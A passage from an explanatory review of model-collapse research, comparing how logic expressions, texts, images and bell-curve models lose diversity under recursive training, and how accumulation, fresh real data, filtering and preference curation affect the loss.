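Compressible data could make a loop repetitive sooner, unrecognisable sooner or unchanging sooner. The image experiments point in different directions on these outcomes.

Under label-guided retraining, the digits became visibly repetitive, while the photographs still differed from one another at the end of their run. This only loosely supports the claim that compressible data becomes repetitive sooner, because the digit run was ten times as long. If spread within classes fell across the whole range marked on each of Vats and colleagues' graphs, the average loss was 1.6% per generation for the digits and 1.9% for the photographs. The digits lost most of their spread in the early generations, so they may have contracted faster than the photographs at first. The graphs can't establish which dataset lost diversity faster, because they use features from different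 networks. Under latent feedback, spread rose on both datasets.

The order is reversed for recognisability. The photographs lost most of their content within five generations of label-guided retraining, while the digits were still readable after 100. Step 2 of the argument may help explain this. The pattern that all 7s share is enough to identify a 7, so a digit can lose its individual slant and stroke width and remain readable. Photographs of cats share little more than a blur, pixel by pixel. If a model keeps the shared pattern longest, compressible classes should stay recognisable for longer, even if they become repetitive.

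As measured by FID, the photographs also stopped changing well before the digits did, both under label-guided retraining and in latent feedback. This is evidence against compressible data settling faster, though FID may not detect changes between images that no longer show anything recognisable.

### Logic expressions that become correct and identical

Logical expressions are highly structured text, and their correctness is easy to check. Briesch and colleagues wrote a short procedure that generates them by combining True and False with "not", "and" and "or", nested up to five levels deep. They used it to collect 10,000 different expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". In each of 50 generations, they trained a small language model from scratch and drew 10,000 expressions from it. They measured diversity as the number of edits needed to turn one expression into another,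 divided by the length of the longer one and averaged over all pairs.

Under full replacement, the output became more correct as it lost variety. About a fifth of the first model's expressions evaluated to False, but by the sixth generation every expression evaluated to True. Diversity fell steeply from the start, but the number of distinct expressions stayed stable until about the tenth generation, so anyone tracking only that number would have noticed the loss late. About 400 distinct expressions were left by the 15th generation, fewer than ten by the 21st, and one by the 39th.

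The same process probably caused both changes. The False expressions departed from the main pattern, and the loop removed them along with legitimate variety. When Briesch and colleagues started with only False expressions, the first model produced some True ones, and these later disappeared in the same way.

Sharpened sampling is a likely cause. The team used a temperature of 0.8, which is equivalent to raising probabilities to the power 1.25. Repeating this for five rounds would turn an 80:20 split between True and False into about 99:1, close to what happened. The match is only approximate because the program applied the temperature to one token at a time.

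The loss was slower when some old or real data remained:

| How each new dataset was built | Fall in diversity over 50 generations |
|---|---|
| New samples only | 100% |
| 90% of the previous dataset, 10% new samples | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and every generation so far | 30% |
| Everything so far, plus a new batch with 10% fresh real data | 22% |
| Everything so far, plus a new batch with 25% fresh real data | 11% |

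The expressions are compressible in the sense that a few lines of code can generate them. But the experiment can't show whether this sped up the loss. Briesch and colleagues could have varied the complexity of the data by changing the depth of nesting, but they used one setting throughout. Each result in the table also comes from a single run.

One of their additional tests comes closer to a comparison. They ran full-replacement loops for ten generations, five times from each of three starting sets: all True, all False, and half of each. The mixed set takes about one more bit per expression to describe, because the truth value varies too. Its diversity fell slightly more slowly, as expected if more compressible data loses diversity faster. But the five mixed runs differed widely. One quickly moved to all True and another to all False, a third moved slowly towards True, and two kept the balance.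 With this much variation between runs, such a small difference in speed is weak evidence.

### Which texts lose more

A more direct test compares many datasets under the same procedure. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They first ran loops on five whole datasets, and the losses of quality and diversity differed greatly. Both fell with one of the two Reddit datasets, but neither fell much with tweets by US senators.

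To find out why, they took 200 groups of texts from each of four datasets and ran two loops on each group, for a total of 1,600 loops of 20 generations each. In every generation, they fine-tuned a fresh language model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on texts from a growing pool. They then added 4,000 texts to the pool. The model generated an eighth of these in one loop and a quarter in the other, and the rest were new human texts.

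For each loop, they compared the last generation's output with the first's. They measured semantic diversity by how far apart the texts lay in the feature space of a language model, and had another model rate quality from 0 to 100. A regression on all the loops then related six properties of the human texts to the losses:

| Human texts with more of this property | Loss of semantic diversity | Loss of quality |
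|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Greater | Greater |
| Gaussianity | Greater | Greater |
| Quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| Semantic diversity | No clear link | Smaller |
| Length | No clear link | Greater |
| Positive sentiment | No clear link | Smaller |

These results don't support a single rule about compressibility. Texts with low lexical diversity repeat the same words and phrases, so they compress well together, but they lost less than lexically varied texts. This is the opposite of what would happen if compressible data sped up the loss. Texts with low semantic diversity are compressible in another sense, because they cover similar subjects, and they lost more quality. The pooled results show no clear link between semantic diversity and how much of it was later lost, but in some datasets the more semantically diverse groups kept more of their diversity.

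Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions. Kovač and colleagues based it on Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with the other texts. A high Self-BLEU score means low diversity, so the interpretation of this result depends on whether they reversed the scale. Their name for the measure implies that they did.

The sampling method may also explain part of the link. It used a high temperature of 1.5, but also discarded any token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one. This cutoff removes rare words, and varied text contains more of them.

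The Gaussianity result is harder to interpret. Kovač and colleagues placed the texts on a two-dimensional map, fitted a bell curve to them and used its Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, as the score. For a bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood, this score depends only on the number of texts and the determinant of their covariance, so it measures how widely the texts spread over the map. Two groups with the same number of texts and the same covariance get the same score even if one forms a bell curve and the other forms two separate clusters.

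The regressions also can't show that any of these properties caused the losses, because groups that differ in one property may differ in others. Kovač and colleagues manipulated one property, quality, by splitting datasets into subsets of different quality. On the two Twitter datasets, higher-quality texts lost a smaller share of their quality. They found a clear effect on diversity in only one of the four datasets they tested, the senators' tweets.

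A model's own biases can also affect which kinds of variety disappear. With Wikipedia, the losses were greatest when synthetic texts made up an intermediate share of each new batch, rather than all of it. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic texts because these already match the models' biases. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where the real data were whole numbers and the model had a built-in bias toward even ones, but only when the real data contained no even numbers. In that simulation, whether a number counted as a departure depended on the model as well as the data.

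In loops that started with different mixtures of the senators' left-wing and right-wing tweets, extreme tweets on both sides gave way to neutral ones, which resembles a drift towards typical examples. But when the original tweets leaned moderately to the right, the final output leaned to the left, so the loop didn't simply converge on the average of its starting data.

In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia texts together and measured the loss of quality and diversity separately for each source. Of 21 significant links between a property of the data and a loss, only three linked a property of one source to a loss in another. Different parts of a mixed dataset can therefore lose quality and diversity at different rates, and the compressibility of the whole dataset would not predict which part loses most.

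## When real data, filtering or correction prevents the loss

Vats and colleagues retrained their models under full replacement, with no real data after the start. Training loops that keep old data or receive new real data lose much less diversity. The amount of real data needed depends on the cause of the loss. Even a small share lets random errors cancel out eventually, but counteracting sharpened sampling takes far more.

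### Why accumulation keeps the error bounded

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which predicts a number from d input features. Each real output is a fixed weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those outputs.

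Each fit misses the weights behind its data by a random error eₙ. Under full replacement, the next model inherits the whole error and adds its own, so the estimated weights follow ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and after n rounds the expected error on real data is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Under accumulation, the nth model fits n batches of equal size at once. Because every batch has the same inputs, the result is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n − 1 fits average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest one is ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The new weights are therefore ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n, and the expected error is

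σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so each model's error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's however long the loop runs, even though the real share of the data approaches zero.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could be the real reason for the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a loop that discards old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round, to match the size of the accumulated pool. Its error grows roughly with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which has no upper limit. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the errors are:

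| Rounds | Full replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The regression can't lose variety in its outputs, because the program adds noise of the correct size every time. Kazdan and colleagues studied a model that can lose variety, a bell curve refitted each round to all the data so far. If each round adds n samples, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, which is 84% with ten samples per round and 98% with 100. If each round's samples instead replace all earlier data, the variance approaches zero.

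Experiments with neural networks mostly show the same thing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Error on the original stories rose under replacement, and rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. Training the first model for longer or shorter made no significant difference, which suggests that a weak first model alone doesn't make later models deteriorate. Training too briefly in every round could still do harm, as may have happened with the animal photographs.

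Accumulation was less successful with faces. Under replacement, variational autoencoders retrained on CelebA eventually produced the same face in every image. Under accumulation, error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer had glasses or accessories. Average error can therefore grow slowly even as minor features disappear.

### A fixed training budget

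Training on all the data accumulated so far takes more compute each round, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested accumulation with subsampling, in which each model trains on a random subset of the pool whose size stays constant. Their five tasks included fitting bell curves, training on TinyStories and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 language models on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. With subsampling, error on real data rose more slowly than under replacement but faster than under full accumulation, and it typically levelled off at a higher value than with the full pool.

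The bell curve shows why. The mean of a random subset differs slightly from the mean of the pool, and the next batch of samples carries that error. But the batch makes up only 1/n of the pool after n rounds, so its effect on later models shrinks as before. Only the newest model's own subsampling error remains. By this reasoning, the squared error of the mean levels off at about 1.8 times its level under full accumulation.

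Rare forms are less secure than this average implies. An example from the original data has only a 1% chance of being in the hundredth training set, so any single model may lack it. The example stays in the pool, however, so a later model can learn it again, which is impossible under full replacement.

In a separate test, Kazdan and colleagues asked whether the number of real examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic text, and found that both the number and the share affected the error. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number to add was about 1,024. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic text almost always made the model worse. Training on real data alone could even give better results than training on a mixture with ten times as many real examples.

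### How much real data is enough?

The loops above receive no real data after the start. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer studied a pool of data that grows each round. Each new batch adds both synthetic and fresh real examples, with no record of which are which. The result depends on the real share of each new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the pool. The estimates converge to the true bell curve if and only if these products sum to infinity over all rounds.

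With batches of equal size, the batch in round t is roughly 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough, for example like 1/ln t but not like 1/√t.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If α is the synthetic share of each batch, the real examples in round t remove a fraction of about (1 − α)/t of any existing error. The square of an early error therefore shrinks like 1/t^(2(1 − α)), while squared sampling error shrinks like 1/t. When α is below one half, sampling error shrinks more slowly and sets the overall speed, so halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, as it would with purely real data. When α is above one half, the early error sets the speed. Halving the squared error then takes four times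 as much data at a synthetic share of 75%, 32 times as much at 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

Any steady supply of real data eventually brings recovery in the bell-curve model. This qualifies Xie and Hu's warning that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed, but at 99% synthetic data, recovery would take so long that the warning holds in practice.

Turgeman and Tirer also tested diffusion models on CIFAR-10. They began with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 images per round until the ninth model had a pool of 45,000. The first model's FID was 33.8. The table compares the ninth model with a model trained only on the real images in the same pool:

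| Synthetic share of each batch | FID of the ninth model | FID with real images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | Above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Both loops that mixed real and synthetic images improved on the first model, as the theory predicts. Identifying and removing the synthetic images would have helped much more at 75% than at 25%. But each result comes from a single run, and from the fourth round on, the team trained the 75% models differently, continuing from the previous model at a lower learning rate instead of starting afresh. The 75% loop also stopped improving before the end, which the theory doesn't predict. FID can't show whether the remaining gap is in variety or realism.

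### Real data against sharpened sampling

Turgeman and Tirer assume that the model's samples follow its learned distribution. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) instead allows sampling at any temperature, as does Marchi's earlier work on closed-loop learning. In the 2026 paper, the model has n possible outputs, and a growing data pool receives μ human examples for every synthetic one.

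The analysis measures distance between distributions with the Fisher–Rao metric, arccos(Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), because Euclidean distance can be small even between very different distributions when there are many outputs. For example, if one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 outputs and another over the other half, they share no outputs, but their Euclidean distance is only 0.02. Their Fisher–Rao distance is π/2, the maximum, regardless of the number of outputs. An earlier threshold for human data was too lenient because it relied on Euclidean distance.

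With perfect training and a temperature of 1, the new threshold is about 2/δ² human examples per synthetic one, where δ is the probability of the rarest output. Ten equally common outputs would require 200 human examples for each synthetic one, and 1,000 outputs two million. This ratio is sufficient but not necessary, because sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't change the proportions, so any steady supply of human data eventually restores them, in line with Turgeman and Tirer's result.

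The equation behind the threshold is more useful for sharpened sampling. With perfect training, the loop settles where

sharpened share + μ × human share = (1 + μ) × model's share.

Take the two templates at 60:40 from earlier, with every probability raised to the power 1.1 before sampling. The equation gives these end states:

| Human examples per 100 synthetic ones | Larger template's final share |
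|---|---|
| 50 | 62% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 0 | 100% |

Any amount of human data stops the larger template from taking over completely, but one human example per 100 synthetic ones preserves almost none of the balance between templates. A developer who sharpens the samples can't rely on the finding that an arbitrarily small share of human data is enough.

### Filtering by recognisability

If new real data is unavailable, a developer can try to remove the worst synthetic examples. Cai and colleagues developed a filter for diffusion models that uses features from the middle layer of the first model, which had learned only from real images. They measured how clearly these features separate groups of images, using a score that is zero when feature vectors from different groups are at right angles. For two groups with one feature vector each, both of length 1, the score is 0.59 if the vectors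 are identical.

In a loop without real data, the score rose from round to round on both MNIST digits and CelebA faces, meaning that the groups became harder to tell apart. But the score describes a whole batch and gives only a weak signal when the batch mixes real and synthetic images, so Cai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of the real images. Their method, latent space filtering, ranks the images in the pool by the probability the classifier assigns to each image's correct label, and trains the next model on the highest-ranked images.

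Over five rounds of fine-tuning, the filter selected more real images than random choice did, although it had no information about which images were real. It achieved a lower FID than random choice from the same pool, with similar precision and recall. The filter also needed little compute, because its classifier has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million in the diffusion model.

Much of the filter's gain probably comes from recovering the original photographs and digits, as with the entropy-based selection Shi and colleagues tested. A developer who has kept the real images separate could reuse them without the filter. The filter is more useful when real and synthetic images are mixed and nobody has recorded which is which.

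Favouring recognisable images may also reduce variety, much as guidance does. A real 7 that looks somewhat like a 1 gets a low score, so the filter may discard valid but unusual digits along with bad samples. Recall didn't show this loss over five rounds, but it might over a longer loop.

Correction can narrow the output more directly. Cai and colleagues also tested an existing method that groups the real images into clusters and moves each synthetic image to the nearest cluster centre. Precision remained moderate, but recall fell and FID rose. Another method, which uses the difference between successive models to push samples away from the latest errors, became unstable over several rounds. Other corrections target only one cause, such as shrinking the sampler's stopping time over the rounds, which removes leftover noise but does not address sharpening.

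### Curation by preference

People also filter synthetic data when they publish the images they like and delete the rest. Suppose a model draws 7s in two styles, and someone repeatedly looks at two samples and keeps one for the next training set. If the samples differ in style, the person picks the barred 7 60% of the time. If barred 7s have a share p, their share in the next round is

p + 0.2 × p(1 − p).

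Starting from 40%, barred 7s reach 84% after ten rounds and 98% after 20. The person had only a mild preference and always kept some of both styles, but repeated selection still made the 7s nearly uniform. Simulated preferences similarly reduced the output of a CIFAR-10 loop to a single class. Each 7 may be perfectly good, so a quality check would not reveal the loss.

Real data limits this effect too. If half of every training set consists of new real 7s, of which 40% are barred, the share of barred 7s settles at about 45%. The selected half still shifts the model towards the preferred style, but the real data partly offsets that shift.

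### Models that train on each other's output

Models trained on web data learn from the output of many other models as well as their own. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a network in which each model has its own real data and receives synthetic data from others. The paper measures diversity between models by the distance between the average features of their outputs.

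If influence runs equally in both directions along every link and each model reproduces its training mixture exactly, they prove that

diversity between models ≤ diversity between their real data / (1 + λμ₂)².

Here λ is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. For example, one model's real data contains only plain 7s, represented by −1, and another's contains only barred 7s, represented by +1. Each model trains on half real and half synthetic data, and the synthetic half comes equally from both models, so λ and μ₂ are both 1. The models' averages settle at −0.5 and +0.5, so the variance between them falls to a quarter of its original value.

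But the example also shows that models can become more alike without losing variety overall. The plain-7 model now draws barred 7s a quarter of the time, and the other model draws plain ones just as often. Each model has become more varied, and their combined output is still half plain and half barred. Researchers therefore need to measure diversity between models separately from diversity within each one.

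Wei and colleagues tested the theory on two diffusion models and two flow-matching models pretrained on CIFAR-10. One model had real photographs from all ten classes, while the others each had photographs from only two or three. In every round, each model generated 10,000 images and trained on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. The models' outputs generally grew more alike with more synthetic data and denser networks.

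Diversity fell as the synthetic share rose in all but the isolated models. Wei and colleagues attribute this exception to instability, because models that deteriorate in different ways also become less alike. In a separate experiment where all four had the full set of real photographs, FID rose with the synthetic share in every network, so connecting the models did not remove the need for real data.

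### How close real training comes

The best available figures are for text. In the Pew study, over a third of the dated pages published since the release of ChatGPT showed signs of AI writing. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also put the share at 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive. Among pages of any age, Pew found signs of AI writing in early 2026 on about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

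Detection errors can't explain the trend. The same detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Most of those were probably false alarms, and a similar error rate would account for only a small part of the later figures.

A synthetic share of 35%, or about 186 human pages per 100 synthetic ones, is below the 50% at which learning from a mixed pool slows down in Turgeman and Tirer's model. At that ratio, the sharpening in the earlier example would raise the larger template's share only from 60% to 60.5%. Pages from before ChatGPT also remain available for training. These conditions are far from fully replacing human data with synthetic data, and Kazdan and colleagues consider model collapse unlikely if synthetic data from many models accumulates alongside new real data.

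The 35% is an average over pages published since late 2022, however, so the share among the newest pages is probably higher. It is also a share of pages rather than words, and it does not cover images. A developer who fine-tunes a model mainly on synthetic examples could come much closer to fully replacing real data than the web as a whole does.

### Compressibility and the share of real data

None of these studies varies both the compressibility of the data and the share of real data in a controlled way. Cai and colleagues come fairly close, running several regimes on images of both digits and faces. On both, adding 30% new real images only partly prevented the losses, while accumulation kept the results stable. But the two datasets differ in colour, size and subject as well as compressibility. Kovač and colleagues compared many groups of texts, but the two shares of synthetic data they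 tested on each group were close together.

The regression formula suggests that complex data starts with a larger error whether old data is replaced or kept, but that keeping old data limits the error's growth as well as it does for simple data. With 111 examples, raising the number of features from 10 to 50 increases the first model's error from 0.10 to 0.83. With either number of features, this error is multiplied by n under replacement and by at most 1.64 under accumulation.
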